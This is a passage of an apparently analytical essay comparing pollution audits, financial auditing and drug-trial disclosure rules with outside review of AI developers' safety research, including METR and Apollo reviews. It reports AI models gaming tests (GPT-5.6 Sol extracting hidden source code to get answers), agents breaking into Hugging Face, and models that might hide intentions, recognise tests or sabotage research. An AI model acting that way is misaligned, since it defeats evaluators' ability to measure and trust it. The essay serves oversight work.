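Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates (small particles in the smoke from boilers), auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors seem to have chosen figures that would pass without attracting attention.

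Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that rate by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some misreporting continued, since 39% of particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of re-checks.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, and these firms reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. The difference therefore did not arise simply because better auditors chose to join the new system. This is strong evidence that the old arrangement, more than the auditors' character, produced the false reports.

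About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network to which the four economists belong, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution. That slightly overstates the result, because the fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. A few extremely high readings at plants under the old system also inflate the average effect, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings are capped.

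Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where a bad report had serious consequences. An honest refusal to endorse a safety study may likewise achieve little if the developer can release the model anyway.

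### Why the experiment can't single out one change

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test random assignment, central payment, re-checks and bonuses separately, so every plant in the new system received all four. Comparing the new system with the old therefore shows only the combined effect of the four measures.

They also doubted that the parts would work well alone. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would still attract more business, even with occasional re-checks. If nobody re-checked the readings, auditors could take the higher fee and skip the measurements, or pass some of the money back to the plant. And if the fee did not cover the cost of an honest audit, random assignment would just give each plant a different auditor who didn't do the work properly.

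There are some clues about the separate effects. When the bonuses began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those reported under the old system. This suggests paying for accuracy helped, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that year could explain the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a re-check of one of their plants.

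If an AI developer paid outside reviewers a fixed fee but still chose them itself, it could not count on the same results. Partial reforms may not be enough, since the old Gujarat system failed even though auditors were already rotated and could lose their licences.

According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced changes in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator can choose the assignments. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could fade if re-checkers began colluding with auditors.

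### Internal audit

Internal audit falls between relying on the people who did the work and hiring an outside firm. Internal auditors are employees who examine the company's own operations, such as its controls on payments or data security. The head of internal audit normally reports to both senior management and the board's audit committee. In stronger arrangements, the committee also approves that person's appointment, pay and dismissal.

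An AI developer could have a similar team check AI-produced research. The team could examine logs and closed models that outsiders can't access, and it would report its doubts to the directors rather than only to the author's manager. IESBA lists supervision by a non-executive director as a possible safeguard when an employed accountant has a conflict of interest.

Reporting to the board would mainly reduce the intimidation threat. Separating the reviewers from the research teams would reduce the familiarity threat, and paying the reviewers in cash instead of shares would reduce the self-interest threat. The self-review threat would remain, because the code's definition covers work by anyone in the same organisation. The directors may also want the launch to go ahead, since they answer to shareholders.

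Financial regulators treat internal audit as part of the company. The SEC's cooling-off rule covers the director of internal audit along with the chief executive and the chief financial officer. An outside auditor also generally may not take over a client's internal audit of its finances. Internal audit can catch errors earlier and give the board better information, but a listed company still needs an outside opinion on its accounts.

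### Where the comparison with AI research fails

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts follow agreed rules, not on whether the company is well run or a good investment. The rules set out, for example, when a sale counts as revenue, so two auditors who disagree can at least argue from the same text.

Alignment research has few standards of this kind. Researchers have not agreed which benchmarks a safety method must pass, how large an improvement it must show, or what evidence would justify releasing a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) favours outside audits of AI developers, but describes even the standards for how developers and outside assessors should work together as nascent.

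Independence removes a reason to slant a finding, but it does not give reviewers a way to reach a correct one. In Gujarat, the re-checkers could take a second sample from the same chimney. Outsiders can likewise re-check a benchmark score on an open model, but they cannot re-check a claim that a new model is safe enough to release in the same way. If reviewers and re-checkers share a blind spot, a bonus for agreement would reward them for making the same mistake.

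The lack of standards also makes it easier for self-interest to bias reviewers' judgments. In an experiment by Moore and colleagues, auditors favoured their supposed client when judging cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Outside reviewers may therefore be most useful on the questions where their verdicts are hardest to check.

An auditor examines a financial year that has already ended, whereas AI developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. An endorsement of a safety method would therefore need to specify the model and version that the endorser examined.

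Financial auditing has not solved the problem of payment either, because the company still pays the auditor, although its audit committee may make the choice. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Big audit firms should be more careful because they have valuable reputations to protect, but Duflo and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough without a regulator. An AI developer that copied the rules for financial auditors would still pay its own examiners, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives.

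## Conflict-of-interest rules in drug research

Regulators let drug companies test the products they hope to sell. The company usually designs and pays for the trials of a new drug, and its employees often analyse the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the drug may go on sale, rarely runs trials itself but makes sure it can check the company's. Its officials know which trials began, what each one set out to measure and what happened to the patients.

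Like drug companies, frontier AI developers test their own products, and outsiders would struggle to take over the work. Drug research is therefore a closer model than auditing for how to handle research by an interested party. There is also far more evidence about how well its safeguards work.

### From registration to publication

Before a trial enrols its first patient, the company records in a public registry which drug it will test, on how many people, and by what main measurement (the "primary outcome") it will judge success. If the trial fails, outsiders can see that it existed and whether the company later promotes a different measurement that happened to look better.

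Medical journals pushed drug companies to register their trials before the law did. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) report in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that the US government opened a registry in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance, and the next year registrations rose by 73% in five months. Congress made registration compulsory for many trials in 2007. Enforcement has been lax, and according to Turner and colleagues, the government had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

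The FDA also requires companies to disclose the finances of the investigators who treat or assess patients (21 CFR Part 54, in eCFR's *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators*, 1998). Companies must report any pay that depends on a trial's outcome and any patent or similar right in the product. They must also report other payments above $25,000, such as consulting fees, and shares worth more than $50,000 in a publicly traded sponsor. If the sponsor is private, they must report every shareholding, because the shares have no public price. The rule also covers spouses and dependent children, and applies until a year after the study ends. Sponsors must collect the information before an investigator joins the trial, according to the University of Kentucky's *FDA Conflict of Interest Policies*.

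If Part 54 applied to AI research, an outside scientist who held even one Anthropic share before the company's listing would have had to disclose it. Now that the company is listed, the scientist would have to disclose a holding of 603 shares or more, at the offer price of $83.

Part 54 requires much less disclosure about the sponsor's own staff. The company identifies them as employees but need not report what they own. Under the same rule, an Anthropic researcher with $8.7 million in unvested options would be listed only as an employee, while a professor with $60,000 in shares would have to declare them. Officials can reasonably assume that any employee has a stake, and they have other ways to check the data, which someone with only the employee's endorsement lacks.

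A disclosed interest doesn't automatically disqualify a study. SEC rules forbid auditors to own shares in a client, but the FDA weighs the size of an investigator's interest against the design of the trial. It worries less if most of the investigators have no stake, if the investigators don't know which patients received the drug, or if someone else measures the outcome. If it has serious doubts, it can audit the investigator's data, ask for further analysis or independent studies, or refuse to rely on the trial.

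While a large trial is running, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians often reviews the results. Its members can see how patients on the drug compare with those on the placebo, which the company and the investigators normally can't. They can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is doing harm or is already clearly effective.

The data monitoring committee also guards against false positives from stopping a trial early. If a company tests a useless drug, checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as they look significant at the usual 5% level, its chance of a false success is about 14%, not 5%. The sponsor usually chooses and pays the committee's members, so they are not fully independent, and many smaller trials don't have a committee.

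When the company applies to sell the drug, it must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. The agency already has the protocols, so it knows which trials to expect, and its statisticians can redo the analysis from individual patients' records.

Other researchers may still see less than the FDA does. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers requested the agency's files on six antidepressants. The files left out the average improvement in nine trials that failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found the figures for only four of those trials, on a company's website.

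Journals apply their rules last, and require authors to declare their financial ties and explain the sponsor's role. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors reserves authorship for people who contributed substantially, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version and accept responsibility for it. It does not accept AI systems as authors, because they can't take responsibility. Editors mostly have to trust what authors tell them.

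### Results that favour the sponsor

Even with these safeguards, trials tend to favour whoever pays for them. The best-known evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. It combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

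Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of sponsored studies did.

Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard measures of quality, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was receiving the treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checklists miss an industry bias. For example, a company can run a trial flawlessly but compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival, or choose an outcome that it expects to favor its drug.

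Some of the gap may be innocent, because companies have good reason to fund large trials mainly for drugs they already expect to work. But this doesn't explain as well why, in the same review, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did (risk ratio 0.83).

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of trials with at least one company employee among the authors and 78.8% of those with none. The difference doesn't prove that staff slant results, because companies may assign their own scientists to the most promising drugs. Both figures are probably higher than in ordinary trials, because successful trials attract more citations.

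Outsiders could read the full protocol for 359 of the 409 trials but could get the data for only five. A protocol shows what the researchers planned, but redoing the analysis requires the data.

Staff who endorse AI-produced safety research could introduce the same kinds of bias. An endorser can correctly confirm that the code matches the write-up and the scores are real, even if colleagues chose a benchmark that favored the method.

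### The antidepressant trials that journals left out

The FDA receives the results of failed trials, so researchers can use its records to find what journals left out. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published versions.

The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, made them look positive, and only three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. Published effects were also 32% larger than those in the FDA's data.

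Of the 48 papers that presented a trial as positive, 77% described a trial that the FDA also considered positive. Reading more of the papers would not have helped a doctor much, because most of the negative trials were unpublished. The researchers couldn't tell whether the authors and companies had failed to submit these trials or the journals had rejected them.

Published trial reports can also be biased. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* followed 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. The FDA considered 52 of them negative or questionable. Journals published 25 of these, but ten appeared positive because they omitted or switched outcomes, and five more had abstracts that called the treatment effective. The other ten reported the failure plainly.

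In 2022 Turner and colleagues compared the older drugs with four newer ones. In the table, the effect is the difference between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations. The counts for the older drugs differ slightly from the 2008 counts.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Year of approval | 1987 to 2002 | 2008 to 2013 |
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
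| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Average effect in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Reporting clearly improved, and Turner and colleagues found no bias for the two newest drugs. The exaggeration of the average effect halved, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved. But companies left six negative trials of the newer drugs unpublished. They combined two others into a single paper that used a different method of handling dropouts and reported a significant benefit.

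Turner and colleagues think registration and the 2007 law probably played a major part in the improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may have caused much of it anyway. The newer trials were also about three times as large, which may have made them harder to leave unpublished.

Nobody could do a similar study of AI-produced research, because no outside body has a complete record of developers' experiments. Anthropic published its disappointing result with Claude Sonnet 4, but outsiders cannot tell how many other disappointing results exist.

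### Ghostwriting and AI authorship

Ghostwriting is a different problem, in which the named author of a paper did not write it. Some of the best documentation comes from lawsuits over rofecoxib, a painkiller that the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx and withdrew over links to heart attacks. The lawsuits, which Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle, made many of its internal documents public.

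Joseph Ross and colleagues analysed those documents in *JAMA* in 2008. They found that Merck's employees, sometimes with hired publishing firms, had prepared reports of trials and then recruited academics as authors, often listing them first or second. For review articles, which summarise other people's research, marketing staff planned the papers, firms wrote them, and academics often received a fee to be the only named author. Of 24 articles about trials, 22 disclosed Merck's financial support, but only 36 of 72 review articles disclosed either the company's sponsorship or a payment to the author.

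Documents from lawsuits against one company can't show how common ghostwriting was elsewhere. But according to a Fierce Pharma news report, the study described it as apparently widespread in the industry.

A researcher who signs a paper that an AI system produced can resemble the academics Merck recruited. Readers take the name to mean that a qualified person did the work or supervised it closely. If that person saw only the finished draft, they may not know which analyses the writer tried and abandoned. In Anthropic's August study, each winning method came from about 150 scored attempts, so someone who read only the final write-up would have missed most of that work.

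The actual writer isn't neutral in either case. Merck's marketing staff wanted to sell a drug. An AI system owns no shares, but its developer trained it partly on human approval, which may have taught it to make results sound more convincing than they are.

The comparison fails where the AI's role is public. Merck's review articles misled readers because many hid who was behind the work, whereas Anthropic mentioned its automated researchers in the titles of both its studies. Merck also wanted academics' names because a university post made its papers look independent, and a staff endorser's name can't do that. An outside endorser who accepts a developer's fee to sign a finished paper would be a closer parallel.

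Medical journals commonly ask authors to state what each of them contributed. A staff member who endorses AI-produced research could likewise state whether they chose the benchmark, read the logs, reran the code or only read the paper. Readers would then also know which meaning of "sound" the endorser had in mind.

### What happens when people disclose a conflict

Disclosure takes little effort, and a developer could start immediately. It works only if people can correct for a conflict they know about, and if disclosing it doesn't lead the adviser to give worse advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found problems with both assumptions.

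Cain describes the experiment in a dissertation of the same title. Some of the 147 students estimated the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from a metre away, and earned more for accurate estimates. Others acted as advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed high. Only half of the groups with this conflict of interest disclosed it, in large bold type under the suggestion.

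The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. The advisers also gave private estimates, which they were paid to make accurately. Advisers with a conflict made suggestions that exceeded their private estimates by an average of $3.32 when the conflict was undisclosed and by more than $7 when it was disclosed.

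Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, so a warned estimator had to mark the advice down by $4 more than an unwarned one to reach the same estimate. Cain and colleagues concluded that people generally don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the conflict.

They suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice, and may also feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both explanations in further experiments and again found that disclosure could backfire. An endorser of research can exaggerate through word choice, such as calling a result "strong" instead of "promising".

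Even blunt warnings can fail. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The students' answers still followed the figure, and the warnings made no significant difference.

Later experiments were more favourable to disclosure, including three reviewed in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020). Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found the same effect when the people advised could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first.

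Cain and Banker reply that these experiments mostly tested deliberate lying. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew the true value within a narrow range, so anyone who went outside it had obviously lied. Church and Kuang's advisers were certain to be punished for bad advice if the person they advised asked for a penalty. Real advisers usually have a plausible defence, and many believe what they say.

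Cain is defending earlier work here, but the argument is good, and Church and Kuang themselves acknowledged that penalties would be weaker outside the laboratory. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, with advisers who had reputations to protect. They warn that compulsory disclosure can still make bias worse, and add that it may be unnecessary where advisers have to compete for clients.

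Cain and Banker's reply also suggests that disclosure would help more when staff vouch for a score on a benchmark that anyone can rerun than when they call a new model safe enough to release. Staff probably believe that a model they call safe is safe, and they can plausibly defend the claim whatever happens.

### How doctors treat industry-funded trials

Readers of medical research react to disclosure more strongly than the students with the coin jars did. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent 503 specialists in internal medicine summaries of made-up drug trials, and 269 took part. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary said about funding.

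The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones and were more willing to prescribe a drug when the trial's methods were strong. But Kesselheim and colleagues found that industry funding made doctors less willing to believe a trial or act on it, regardless of its quality. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, according to a summary by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study.

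Doctors may behave differently with real patients. According to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a reply on NEJM's website, the participants knew that the trials were fictional and that the study was about funding. That may have made them more suspicious than they would be when skimming a journal.

According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) at Harvard Law School, Kesselheim and colleagues worried about the result because they thought rigour should count for more than funding. If doctors ignore a good trial, patients may miss out on a useful drug. But the Cochrane review gives doctors a reason for suspicion. If sponsored trials are biased in ways that the usual measures of rigour don't capture, it makes sense to discount even a trial that looks rigorous, though nobody knows by how much.

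Readers can learn from a disclosure that a stake exists, but not how much it has biased the judgement. Students can therefore trust biased advice too much, and doctors can be too sceptical of careful trials. People who read an endorsement by an AI developer's employee have the same difficulty, and they usually already know where the endorser works. Learning the size of the endorser's shareholding might make them more suspicious, but they still would not know how much to discount the endorsement.

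### Safeguards that developers could adopt now

A developer could register a safety study before its AI begins work. The entry would list the model, the benchmarks and the scores that count as success or failure. Anthropic's August agents had to describe each method before seeing its results, but registration would also commit the company in advance to what it will claim about the whole project.

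Registration matters more when an AI can try many ideas cheaply. Suppose that none of 150 methods works, and that each has an independent 5% chance of appearing to. The chance that at least one looks successful is

1 − 0.95¹⁵⁰ ≈ 99.95%

If the developer then registers the best one and tests it once on fresh data, the chance of a false success falls back to 5%. The AI can search as freely as before, and readers know which test to trust.

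Thresholds also need to be fixed in advance. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) find that safeguards are much weaker in technology research than in medicine. They describe a study by Meta's researchers that used a lenient significance threshold (p below 0.1) when measuring Facebook's benefits for well-being. A later collaboration with academics, on possible harms to elections, used stricter corrections. It found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, but classed the result as not significant because the corrected value was 0.076, which would have met the earlier study's threshold.

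Registration is easier to evade in AI research than in medicine. A drug trial needs hospitals, patients and often years, so a company can hardly run one in secret. Each method in the August study needed only about half an hour on one graphics processor, so a developer could run a test privately, see that it succeeded, and only then register it and run it again. Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise the same problem with "registered reports", for which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results. A company that already has the data can check the results before it submits the plan.

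Companies can also change the conditions of a registered study. Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during its election research and did not tell readers of the published studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting a factory with air filters only while someone is measuring its pollution. An AI developer could alter a model or its software between registering a test and running it, so the registration should identify the exact version.

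Full logs would expose some of these problems. A developer could give them to a few outsiders under a confidentiality agreement, which would protect trade secrets and dangerous prompts. The outsiders could count the failed attempts, look for cheating and check whether anyone ran the registered test early. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of each log when the run ends, to show that nobody has edited it. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from the file, and even a tiny edit would change it. But hashes can't show that the developer handed over every log.

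A monitoring committee would also be fairly easy to copy. Outsiders could hold the final test questions and limit how often the AI agents submit answers, which would have prevented the unlimited submissions in Anthropic's April study. If the committee saw the scores before the company did, the company could not stop the search when the scores happened to be high.

Financial disclosure would add less. Much of Anthropic's staff would probably exceed a $50,000 threshold, so disclosure would hardly distinguish one endorser from another. It would be more useful for outside endorsers, whose ties to a developer readers might not suspect, but compliance could be poor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people who had received grants or fellowships from Meta, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. The two numbers aren't directly comparable,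 since some recipients may have published nothing relevant and others several papers. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found papers whose authors named a company as a funder and still declared no competing interests.

AI journals and conferences could make some of this compulsory, as medical editors did when they refused to publish unregistered trials. But they have less power over AI developers than medical journals have over drug companies, because a drug company needs good journals to persuade doctors, while a developer can publish a safety study on its own website and still reach a large audience.

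### Safeguards that need a regulator

The FDA can demand complete results because a company can't sell a new drug without its approval. It can refuse to consider an application that lacks the required financial disclosures, and if the data look doubtful, it can insist on another study before approving the drug. No regulator has that power over the release of AI models, so a developer that withholds a failed experiment usually loses nothing unless someone leaks it.

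The FDA knows roughly what an antidepressant trial should measure and employs people who can judge the result. Even with a law behind it, a similar regulator for AI would have to decide which safety tests matter before researchers have agreed on them. It would also need enough technical staff to read the logs of experiments that AI agents can run by the thousand. The uncollected fines for missing trial results suggest that a duty to report may achieve little without enforcement.

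Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest a more modest law, under which technology companies would have to disclose what experiments they run, even if they keep the results private. Outsiders could then see which studies went unpublished and ask why. A stronger version would force companies to publish internal research after a set period. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that companies might respond by doing less research. That would be a serious problem for AI safety if developers stopped looking for faults they would have to reveal.

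## How outside review of AI developers works now

No regulator requires frontier developers to submit their safety research the way the FDA requires drug companies to submit their trial data. Some developers invite outside reviewers on terms the two sides negotiate. These terms determine who picks and pays the reviewer, what the reviewer sees, whether the company can block the report, and whether anyone finds out if the company withdraws partway through. Many of the examples below come from METR's work because it has written frankly about its own terms.

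### Two reviews of one risk report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial version of a document that its safety policy would require for more capable future models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the drafts, as did Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, with Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger as the named reviewers.

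The internal team and METR both saw evidence that Anthropic did not publish. Bowman and colleagues write that both teams endorsed the risk assessment but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Their paper does not separate the internal team's criticisms from METR's. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the two reviews, though not with every concern, and chose to publish before settling the remaining disagreements.

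METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists nine minor issues and three significant ones. An earlier version listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, many of which Anthropic addressed during the review.

Two of the significant issues were about whether Opus 4 could hide bad intentions. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, so people monitoring its chain of thought would notice. METR replied that a model might pursue a bad goal without writing out its reasoning, especially if training had discouraged it from writing about such goals. Opus 4 might also recognise a safety test without reasoning about it, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. The third issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning a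 later model's training data. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

One exchange during the review illustrates what an outsider can add. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including several about whether training had distorted the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer was probably an honest mistake. A colleague could have asked the same question, but might not have thought to ask it if they shared the mistaken belief.

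METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what Anthropic's employees believed. The company asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown between models.

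The matching verdicts don't prove that internal review works as well as outside review. They weren't independent, because Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review soon after METR began. Opus 4 was also an easy case because its limited abilities made the reassuring answer fairly safe, so neither team had to tell the company something that would have stopped a release.

### What a company can remove or block

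METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic read the 2025 review before publication but made no changes. METR also commented publicly on what Anthropic had cut from its own report. METR found the cuts small, clearly marked and justified by the risks of misuse and of helping competitors, and it identified the only ones that mattered to its conclusions. This helps readers because someone who has seen the full text can tell them whether the missing parts are important.

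In 2026 METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. METR (2026) recommended that readers use its review of the February version, which is the one it originally received. Readers who see only a corrected report may never learn what the company wrote without help. METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk but considered several supporting claims weak. It also noted mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

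Anthropic had a general veto over METR's May review, which criticized the survey of 16 staff, but made no redactions. The review included an embarrassing miscount, so the company evidently did not use its veto to protect its image. METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, publishing the reviews on October 20 and November 5. METR's public list of its work gives the subjects of these reviews but not their publication terms. The May terms may not have applied to them, because METR's terms can differ a lot between projects, even with the same company.

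OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

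The same evaluation shows that a reviewer may have to rely on the company's figures. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of its figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

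METR had more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made only minor edits in response. However, each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR explicitly mentioned these changes only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

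Each company could also withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. METR wrote each company a private report first, so a company could have read an unfavourable assessment and then withdrawn. Suppose 20% of private assessments are damaging and half the companies that receive a damaging one withdraw. Only about 11% of the published assessments would then contain damaging findings. Four companies stayed to the end, but under these terms outsiders could not tell whether another company had started and withdrawn.

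METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected its judgement calls, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. Leaving out a claim you can't defend is good practice, but a reviewer that didn't need those relationships might have kept investigating until the claim was either defensible or clearly wrong.

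Outside testers' findings sometimes appear mainly in the company's own documents. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it reports these findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

### Why reviewers depend on developers

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and reviews, so money is not its main tie to the companies. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of around $71 million. This gives it more financial independence than a financial auditor has, since an auditor's client pays for the audit.

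Other reviewers do take money from developers. OpenAI gives assessors either funding or subsidised computing and never makes payment depend on a favourable result, according to a summary by Stan Ventures of OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). This removes the most direct incentive to report favourably, but an assessor may still hope that OpenAI will hire it again.

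METR accepts free use of developers' models and relies on the developers for access it can't get elsewhere. It has listed 15 model evaluations since 2023. It worked with the developer on 12, all of OpenAI or Anthropic models. It did the other three alone, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. Without a company's help, METR can test a closed model after its release, but it can't test the unreleased version or see the raw chain of thought or internal records. If a company stopped cooperating, it would lose some credibility, but METR would lose most of what it needs to study that company.

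### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On September 12, 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix findings before publication. This is sensible when the finding is a security hole that criminals could exploit, but if it is a doubt about a safety study, the model could go on sale before the public hears of it.

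On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. It included protocols on cooling-off periods, disputes and the disclosure of conflicts of interest, all of which resemble parts of the auditing rules. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

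Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, has the most detailed terms for outside review. Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They are to assess whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

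OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its findings. Under another condition, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee privately told Apollo that a colleague's safety study was weak, readers might never hear about it. However, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI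 declined to attest to something.

The other three agreements are narrower or vaguer:

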